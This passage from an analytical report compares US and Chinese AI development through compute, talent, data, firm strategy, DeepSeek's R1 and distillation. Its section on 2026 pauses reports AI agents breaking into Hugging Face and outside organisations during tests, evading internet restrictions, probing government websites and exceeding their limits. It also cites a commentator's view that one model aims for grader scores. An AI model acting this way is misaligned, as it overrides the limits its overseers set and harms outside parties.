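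If the ratio of 16 describes total compute, it conflicts with the national shares. The United States has 75% of the world's compute, so that ratio would leave China with less than 5%, a third of what the AI Futures Project estimates. Growth since 2024 does not obviously explain the difference. The project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. That suggests the United States was adding compute a little over six times as fast as China.

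If it describes training compute, both ratios could be right, provided the United States puts about three times as large a share of its compute into training as China does. Chinese companies do have trouble serving their customers with the chips they have, so they may have little left for training. RAND, however, expects a shortage of chips to have less effect on China's best model than on how many frontier developers the country can support and how much it can deploy. It compares compute to factory equipment, since a country with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product but can't make as many products or sell them as widely.

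Epoch's estimates for individual models allow a rough check. Compute here is in units of 10²⁴ calculations.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

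GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.4 times as much as Qwen3-Max. Grok 4 used almost 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored two points higher. Epoch labels the compute estimates for GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Max speculative, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Even so, the ratios vary so much with the models compared that 16 to one could be accurate for some pairs but not others. The estimates also leave out the experiments a developer runs before training the final model.

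If the right ratio is five, compute alone predicts the average seven-month gap almost exactly, and the aggregate view needs no other factor to explain it. If the ratio is 16, compute predicts a gap of about a year, so something else has shortened it by about five months. Copying is the obvious candidate, since ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work.

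The fivefold ratio is better supported as a measure of national totals, since the AI Futures Project's shares agree with a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers and are close to RAND's. But a model's capability depends on the compute used to develop it, and nobody has published a reliable ratio for that. The close match between the fivefold ratio and the seven-month gap is therefore weak evidence that national totals explain the gap. Copying, skill and the division of chips among firms could each change the gap by several months and largely cancel out. Measured gaps range from four to 14 months, which suggests that something besides the ratio matters, though some of that variation only reflects when companies released their models.

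### Where researchers come from and where they work

China trains far more of the world's top AI researchers than the United States does, judging by authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Ostrovsky (2026) adds in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* that many of them end up working in the United States, but that the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 model had never left China to study or work.

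Qian thinks people exaggerate the return of researchers to China. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. She writes that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and that a shortage of compute leaves their staff less free to try new ideas. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025.

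These findings are compatible because the United States can keep nearly everyone who has already moved there while more of each new generation stays in China. Retention figures don't cover the researchers who stay in China, who include most of the people who built R1. If the trend continues, China's advantage in training researchers will gradually become an advantage in employing them, but too slowly to explain year-to-year changes in the gap.

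The AI Futures Project argues that even a clear Chinese advantage in talent would not matter much. China has four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering, so the project supposes that China might eventually have two to four times as much research talent. In the project's forecast of AI that automates AI research, the research workforce grows 1,000-fold and every new worker is as good as the best human researchers, but progress becomes only 25 times as fast because researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. The project concludes that a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers" by comparison.

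That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. If the speed of research rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the power implied by the project's result is

ln(25) / ln(1,000) = 0.47,

and four times as many researchers would work 4^0.47 = 1.9 times as fast. Algorithms that normally improve threefold in a year would then improve about eightfold. If China had that advantage to itself and kept its methods secret, it would cancel a fivefold disadvantage in compute in a little over a year and a half.

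The project also points out that researchers in China have less compute for their experiments, which is a better reason to doubt this than its comparison of scales. Suppose that doubling both researchers and compute doubles the speed of research, so that the exponents are 0.47 for researchers and 0.53 for compute. With a fifth of the compute, research runs at 5^−0.53 = 0.43 times the speed. Four times as many researchers would bring that up to about 0.8. In this rough calculation, a large advantage in talent makes up for most of the shortage of compute. The effect of talent may be smaller, because the project's 1,000-fold increase also involves better researchers, which makes 0.47 an overestimate.

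The project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that the company considers compute more important. But much of that compute serves customers rather than research, and the total wage bill is a poor guide to the value of the few people who find the important improvements. Späth estimates that fewer than 1,000 people can advance frontier models, which implies that we can learn little from a country's population about how many of them it has.

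The project also argues that methods leak. Researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and users can learn a lot about a model by talking to it. A country with better researchers therefore can't keep all the benefit. This limits what China could gain from talent, but it limits the United States equally. Leaks also make it harder for a single brilliant team to stay ahead.

### Whether a larger population provides better data

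People who argue that China has a data advantage usually cite its surveillance system, its 1.4 billion people and its developers' access to Chinese websites that foreigners cannot easily use. Whether this helps depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text and other material. In post-training, its developer teaches it to do particular tasks, often by rewarding successful attempts.

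Both countries' laboratories pre-train mostly on the same internet. Qian reports that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another, so no developer has all of China's data.

Developers have also been moving their compute to post-training. Qian cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute will rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share will fall from 67% to 7%. Post-training needs specialised material, such as difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, or realistic office and programming tasks. Such material is hard to make from camera footage and chat messages. Qian says the Chinese industry that produces it is at a very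 early stage.

A large population could still help by providing many skilled people to write these tasks, and China may build up that industry. Revenue from a large market might fund more development, but so far it has not made Chinese AI companies rich. The Business Times reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expects the Chinese industry to stay unprofitable until perhaps 2030, because more than 1,100 language models are competing on price. It is also unclear how much difference more money would make. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But in April 2026 Chan testified to a US congressional committee that limited access to both compute and capital is among the reasons Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency and on putting AI to use.

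### Electricity, patents and publications

Americans who worry that China is catching up often point to measures on which it already leads. Fortune's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, mentions patents, publications and robots. Business Today notes that the United States still leads in high-impact patents, so which country is ahead on patents depends on whether one measures their number or their impact. Papers and patents show that a country has many active researchers, but they are a poor measure of who has the best model, partly because developers anywhere can read a published paper.

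Qian argues that people who expect China to win regularly mistake resources for useful capabilities, plans for achievements and a few examples for the whole country. She points out that China generates less electricity per person than the United States, but data centres don't need high national output per person. Her stronger point is China's shortage of advanced chips, although cheap electricity helps China run less efficient ones.

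Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* argues that energy, data and talent matter because compute is useless without them, and an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input. This is a fair objection to counting chips alone. But if the weakest input sets the limit, more of any other input adds nothing. Suppose China had enough electricity for 40 units of AI development but enough chips for only 15. It could carry out only 15 units, even if it doubled its electricity supply. By this argument, the United States has more reason to worry about its own power supply than about China's.

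Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models. It has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but the head of DeepSeek, who has the opposite interest, also says chips are the constraint.

The scarcest input can change. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry whom Ostrovsky quotes, considers energy the input on which the United States is least competitive. The AI Futures Project expects American companies to find enough power through 2028. It thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if export controls stay as weak as they have been. It accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came that late, because the country would then have the chips to use its electricity.

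## How resources are divided among firms, and what the firms do with them

No developer trains a model on its country's whole stock of chips. Rival developers, cloud customers and advertising systems use much of it, and each developer needs part of its own share to answer its customers' requests. The AI Futures Project made this point in 2025 to readers who thought its scenario underrated China. In that scenario, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Because the project puts US compute at five times China's, it had to explain why the lead would be so short.

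### A fivefold advantage that shrinks to twofold

According to the project, capability depends on how much compute a single AI effort can use. In 2025 it estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute, begins pooling its chips in 2026, and puts 10% of the world's compute into a single national effort. American firms stay separate, although the largest grows to 15 or 20%.

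| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc's share of world compute | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Leading project's share of world compute | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 |
| Concentration (s) | 0.20–0.27 | 0.67 | 0.3–0.4 |

China makes up most of its disadvantage here without acquiring more chips. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year on both sides, a 1.5- to 2-fold advantage amounts to a lead of only two to three months. If the Chinese project also gets each new method late, the lead grows to three to five months, which is close to the project's own forecast.

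The project chose assumptions that favour China, namely that China pools almost all its compute within about a year, that American compute barely becomes more concentrated, and that the United States continues to enforce its chip restrictions badly. Relaxing any of these widens the American lead. For example, if the Chinese effort reached only 5% of world compute, the leading American firm would have three or four times as much. Even if the effort had all of China's 15%, it would only match the leading American firm at the low end of that firm's range.

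### How concentrated compute was by late 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, which is roughly a quarter of the world total and more than the project had thought.

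But these companies rent out many of their chips instead of training their own models on them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which owns very little hardware, used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world total.

The American half of the scenario therefore looks about right so far. OpenAI was quadrupling its compute each year while the world total tripled. At those rates, its share of the world's AI compute would rise from 11% to about 15% at the end of 2026 and 19% a year later. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the detailed estimate behind the scenario, gives the same range for the two or three largest developers. Compute can become this concentrated without a merger or government order, because customers and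 investors pay the leading developers, who spend the money on chips. The leaders can't keep gaining share for long, though. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as chip production.

China shows no comparable sign of pooling its compute for one model. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes a coordinated effort resembling the Manhattan Project, but its aim is self-sufficiency in chips. Huawei leads it by coordinating chip factories and equipment makers. Chan says Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not trying to reach AGI. The late-November rankings in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese news site IT之家, include competing models from Moonshot, Alibaba,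 DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. A secret programme wouldn't appear in these rankings, but a government could hardly move two-thirds of the country's AI compute into one project without these firms noticing.

If China's compute stays scattered, the ratio between the leading projects is probably larger than in the scenario. Its exact size is unknown because Epoch AI's estimates for individual developers so far cover only American ones. If the leading Chinese developer had 3% of world compute, the American leader would have roughly four or five times as much. The national totals would then be a fair guide to this ratio, because both countries would be dividing their compute to a similar degree.

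### One national project or several

By the same arithmetic, the United States could make two one-time gains by merging its developers. The first would come from pooling their compute. At the end of 2025, the five largest used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, some 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. At 15-fold annual growth, an increase of that size takes about five and a half months. The second gain would come from serving fewer customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, and moving all of that to research would double its research compute, equivalent to another three months of growth.

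Merging could also reduce the pressure to neglect safety, at least between American firms. In Gan's model, laboratories race less hard when there are fewer of them. A single project would be easier to guard against spies too. But the AI Futures Project warns that strict security slows research, since many researchers would quit if their employer moved them to a military base and banned their phones.

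Private money is a bigger difficulty. The five companies that own most of the world's AI chips made $230 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Their investments over the first nine months of the year equaled 2.3% of American GDP. In the same nine months, Anthropic raised $95 billion from investors and OpenAI raised $122 billion. Much of this money is invested in the hope of beating a competitor or selling to customers whom a national project might stop serving. If a merger drove this money away, it could lose more compute within a year or two than it had pooled.

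A government would also have to choose who runs the project, and American experience suggests that it could easily choose badly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies that could spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model now costs, and judged that three of them, including Meta and xAI, were getting little success for their money. A bloc with several separate projects, rather than one, can find out which management works.

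The case for a merger is strongest when a rival is only a few months behind and the decisive period is short, because a gain of several months matters a great deal and there is no time for funding to run out. Over a longer race, separate projects look better. A Chinese merger would involve a similar choice, but putting two-thirds of the country's compute into a single model would also take chips away from the wide adoption of AI that Chan describes as the government's main goal.

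### Five American developers with different amounts of compute

American developers work under the same federal laws, recruit from the same pool of researchers and buy from many of the same suppliers. Comparing them holds the bloc roughly constant, so differences in their results must come from how much compute each firm has and how the firm uses it.

The table shows compute at the end of 2025 in millions of H100-equivalents, with the range Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. The scores come from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index.

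| Developer | Compute the company owned | Compute its AI developers used | Best score, 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 57 |
| Google | about 5 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 50 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 58 |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 50 or less |
| xAI | at least 0.55 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 50 or less |

The compute-use figures are from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in October, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a score of 50, so no model from Meta or xAI can have scored above 50.

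Chip ownership is almost useless for predicting model quality, since the two firms with the best models own the fewest chips. Capital spending is no better. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, by Chan's figures, yet none of its own models was in the top ten of either the general or the web-development ranking in November. Much of its investment serves customers, including OpenAI.

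Compute use matches model quality more closely. The three firms that used the most compute also had the three best models, although not in the same order. With only five firms, however, chance would produce that match one time in ten. The estimated ranges of compute use also overlap so much that Google may have used more than OpenAI, or less than Anthropic.

The table also provides little evidence about large disadvantages. OpenAI used only 2.8 times as much compute as xAI, a difference equal to less than five months of growth at the usual rate. Its advantage over Anthropic was equal to seven weeks of growth, which is less than the time between many releases. Good choices can clearly overcome a difference of that size. The comparison can't show whether they would overcome a fivefold or tenfold difference, because no American developer in it was that far behind.

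The order among the leaders also changes quickly. The three largest American developers all released new flagship models within ten days in November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*), and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Google was therefore ahead of OpenAI for the week between the releases of Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's best score had risen by ten points in three weeks, and its stock of chips cannot have grown nearly fast enough to explain that gain.

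The ranking also depends on how much compute each model uses per answer, which users can adjust through an "effort" setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum setting. One level down, it tied with its rivals at 62.

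Other tests produce different winners. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it poor at software engineering. In late November, Google held the first three places in Arena's general ranking, with Meta tied for third, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. It is therefore hard to say precisely which of these firms leads, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together by the end of November and xAI was behind them.

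### Why the firms with the most chips did not have the best models

About half of Google's computing for machine learning goes to Google Cloud, which uses some of it to serve customers of Google's own models and rents some to outsiders. Google DeepMind, which builds the company's frontier models, shares the other half with systems such as recommendation engines. Epoch AI's estimate that Google DeepMind gets slightly under half of the company's compute is partly guesswork, but it explains why a company with a quarter of the world's AI compute has no clear advantage over OpenAI. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, so it earns money from a competitor's success.

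Late releases hurt Google as well. Its chief executive had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but the model had not appeared by early September. By then, Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Google recovered in November, which suggests that a firm with enough compute can survive a bad year.

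Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's compute ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Second Thoughts blames dysfunction and frequent leadership changes for Meta's failure to build a leading model with the rest. Meta's Llama models had been the standard choice among open-weight models, but Chan reports that Alibaba's Qwen overtook them in popularity.

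Meta then changed course by offering top researchers enormous pay, promising them as much compute as any competitor had, and putting Alexandr Wang in charge. In April 2026, Axios reported the release of Muse Spark, the new team's first model and the successor to Llama. By early September, Muse Spark 1.3 had passed every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index, although Second Thoughts had seen no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge model from Meta. In October, another Meta model, Muse Wonder, had the highest score on one of the index's nine tests. This case can be used to support either view. Meta fell behind despite having plenty of chips for years, but those chips, and the money to hire a new team, allowed it to catch up so quickly.

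xAI, now part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, had very large clusters of its own. Its Colossus 1 and 2 data centres in Memphis held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025. It had also used far more compute to train Grok 4 than OpenAI used for GPT-5, and got a lower score. In November 2026, Grok 4.7 was 29th in Arena's ranking for web development, behind models from several Chinese firms. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was equal to about half of the compute xAI had been using.

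Anthropic's deal to rent xAI's chips depended on both individual strategy and pooled resources. Anthropic succeeded partly by making better choices than xAI, but it could then use xAI's chips because both companies were in the same bloc. A large rental market lets compute move from firms that use it badly to firms that use it well, which makes a bloc's total compute more valuable even when the firm that first bought the chips fails.

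Anthropic is the best evidence here that firms' choices matter. Its cloud computing bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. That gap should have left it about four months behind, yet its models were level with OpenAI's or ahead of them for much of 2026. This calculation may exaggerate Anthropic's skill, because much of its fleet consists of Amazon's own Trainium chips. It may therefore pay less than OpenAI for each unit of compute and have more compute than its spending suggests.

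Anthropic's compute also grew so quickly in 2026 that figures from December 2025 don't reflect what it used to train its November model. Its spending reportedly doubled from $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Some forecasters expected it to match OpenAI's electrical capacity for computing by the end of the year.

That growth followed Anthropic's commercial success. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $81 billion in October, according to Understanding AI, largely because programmers adopted its coding tool, Claude Code. Good models brought in revenue, which paid for more compute. A correlation between compute and model quality therefore overstates the effect of compute on quality.

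### Research, training and serving customers

A developer with less compute than a rival can still do as much research if it uses a larger share of its compute for research. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and the rest to serve customers. Half of its December total would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic could have matched that by using 73% of its smaller fleet for research, although there is no good public estimate of how it actually divided its compute.

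Anthropic's customers did feel a shortage. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that the company suffered outages and stopped supporting some outside tools as demand grew. In a memo to investors, OpenAI claimed a decisive advantage in capacity and cited an analyst's suggestion that lack of compute was one reason Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model. Anthropic said it restricted access because of the risk of cyberattacks. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that its spending had been wise, so the memo is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. But if Anthropic was short of compute, the shortage limited access to its best model more than the model's quality. RAND expects a chip shortage to affect China in much the same way.

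Even within research and development, the final training run is a small part of the work. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. Developers use experiments to choose methods for a full-scale run, and a developer that chooses well can produce a better model from a smaller run.

Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, for example, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was clearly more capable. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by improving a smaller model through post-training than by pre-training a bigger one. The compute behind a single model is therefore an unreliable way to judge its developer. The example is weaker evidence against the importance of compute as a whole, because OpenAI's total fleet grew about fourfold that year and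 the experiments that led to GPT-5 used part of it.

Chinese developers differ in the same ways. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, far more than a start-up such as Moonshot could spend. Even so, Moonshot's best model was level with Alibaba's, within the margin of error, in Arena's general ranking in late November, but Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max was well ahead in web development.

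### What DeepSeek's R1 cost

The best-known claim that skill can replace compute concerns R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length before answering, and it came out only about four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind, o1. Early reports put R1's training cost at $6 million, but the AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that puts the real cost closer to $1.6 billion.

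The two figures differ by a factor of about 270 because they measure different things. The lower one, $6 million, comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. It covers 2.8 million hours of chip time for training V3, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It badly understates the cost of R1 because it leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. The higher one, $1.6 billion, is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what DeepSeek's whole fleet of servers cost to buy. It badly overstates the cost of R1 because DeepSeek could use those servers for years and for many models. A fair figure would include the experiments and a share of the hardware, and would fall between the two.

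R1 surprised people mostly because they compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the total budgets of American firms. DeepSeek had bought many of its chips before American restrictions took full effect, and the AI Futures Project argues that such successes will be harder to repeat. The project also finds that American models released at about the same time probably offered better performance for their price.

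R1 was still an achievement. If OpenAI had five to ten times DeepSeek's share of world compute, DeepSeek should have been seven to ten months behind, but it was only about four. Better methods probably explain some of the difference, although DeepSeek could also learn from what OpenAI had released. DeepSeek has remained good at making models cheap to run. The software developer Simon Willison noted in 2026 that, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about three cents per task, while models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much. Low running costs help a firm with few chips serve more people, but they don't put it at the frontier. On version 5 of the index, DeepSeek's best score in October 2026 was 32, against 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58 for the leader.

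### Developers that paused in 2026

Firms can also affect the race by choosing not to use the compute they have. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had afterwards paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

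Anthropic had its own incidents, in which its models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards.

In September OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as internet access. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests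 the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

The next Astra model to reach the public was GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. If effective compute multiplies 15-fold a year, a complete stop of two weeks sets a developer back as much as losing a tenth of its compute. A seven-week stop is equivalent to losing about 30%, which is nearly all of OpenAI's estimated advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025. Among firms this evenly matched, one safety decision can matter as much as their difference in resources.

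These figures are upper limits, because OpenAI's pauses covered only some of its work. Shelving a release also delays the public more than it delays the developer, which can keep studying the model and training its successor. thezvi considered GPT-6.2 Astra badly aligned, meaning that it pursued aims its users did not intend, and thought it tended to exceed its instructions and to aim for whatever an automated grader would score highly.

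The American frontier kept advancing despite OpenAI's restraint. In late October Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led the index by one point, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have taken first place if OpenAI had released it. When several developers are close to the front, a pause by one affects which firm leads more than it affects the bloc's lead over its rivals. If the United States had put all its frontier work into a single project, the same pauses would have delayed the whole bloc.

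## How trailing developers use the leader's work

Fast following means gaining capability with fewer resources by learning from, copying or training on a leader's work. ChinaTalk calls it drafting, after the cyclist who rides close behind another and keeps the same speed with less effort. When leading developers pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, the developers behind them have less new work to learn from. In the product R × s × e, fast following raises the follower's e without giving it more chips. If the effect is large, a bloc's chips and its best firm's skill both give it less of an advantage than they seem to, because rivals also benefit from the results.

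### Methods, people and published models

Ideas are the easiest thing to copy, because they leak through papers, conversations and staff who change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little about it was public.

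Trailing developers also benefit from knowing that an approach works, because they don't have to spend money to find out, as the leader did. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

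But American laboratories also read Chinese papers, and they can examine Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that understood a new method the day it appeared might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could learn all the same things by copying others.

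Developers that wait also pay less for training material. Leading developers pay high prices for new datasets and training environments, which suppliers often sell more widely a few months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories waits and pays a tenth of what the other paid for the same material. It gets equally good results a little later and can spend the savings elsewhere.

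Open-weight models let a developer start from a finished model instead of training one from scratch. But the best American models are closed, so open release spreads Chinese work more than it brings American work to China. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones.

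The best open-weight models don't trail the frontier by much. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 that lag had been six to ten months. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are largely another measure of the Chinese lag. They also depend on which models companies choose to release. Baidu began publishing its models' parameters after R1's success, while Alibaba has not published those of Qwen 4.

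Anyone who stole a closed model's parameters would not need any of these channels. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing them.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation is the channel that people argue about most. It trains a model to imitate the answers of another model, usually a stronger one.

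Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is cheap compared with reinforcement learning. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts, its developer must pay for about 100 attempts to get one success to learn from. A follower can get a worked solution for the price of one attempt by using a model that already solves such problems, but the leader has no stronger model to use. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that the labs that distil rivals' models do so mainly as a quick fix for a lack of data, which fits the early state of China's post-training data industry.

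DeepSeek used this method to train a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. The result shows that the method can work well, but it does not show how much Chinese firms have gained from American models, because DeepSeek also owned the stronger model.

The gain depends on the size of the model that learns. Epoch AI compares R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that learned from it. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a test of difficult science questions.

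| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests. Distillation also cut the pre-training compute a model needed to reach a given score, severalfold on GPQA and by a factor of 100 or more on MATH. Judging by MATH alone would greatly overestimate how much distillation improves a model's general ability.

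Epoch AI guesses, from several pieces of evidence it calls patchy, that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several across a broad range of tasks. It thinks the reduction is less than tenfold and expects followers to also need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Fist and colleagues add that a small model gains less from distilling a large American one, so a shortage of chips also limits how much a developer can copy, and the follower's e depends partly on its R.

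### Anthropic's figures and the Chinese replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 16 million exchanges. In September it reported that five Chinese firms had sent more than 180 million messages over five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims, and outsiders cannot check its records or how it linked accounts to companies.

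Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the whole Chinese industry depends on distillation to the same degree, because one firm accounted for more than four-fifths of the total each time. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in February, according to ChinaTalk, and Alibaba for more than 151 million of the messages in September, according to 80,000 Hours. Moonshot collected much less both times, yet an expert in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* thinks its Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model of the summer. The amount of Claude data a firm collected is therefore a poor guide to how good its models were.

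The claimed amounts are still large enough to matter. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic: Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. However, a model could learn to identify itself this way from the many Claude and ChatGPT outputs posted online.

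Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot denied that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and credited changes to the model's architecture. The White House says Moonshot used both distilled data and banned American chips. Both accounts could be partly true, since a better architecture and distilled data could each have helped.

Other Chinese replies defend distillation. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique and objects to Americans describing it as theft. According to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers consider it wrong, because American companies built their own models on text they had taken freely from the internet. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) reports that in late July Beijing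 accused American firms of copying Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation. Trivium describes a newer argument that banning distillation is an unfair trade practice. These replies may matter for trade law, but they don't establish how much distillation has helped.

### Whether copying halves the gap

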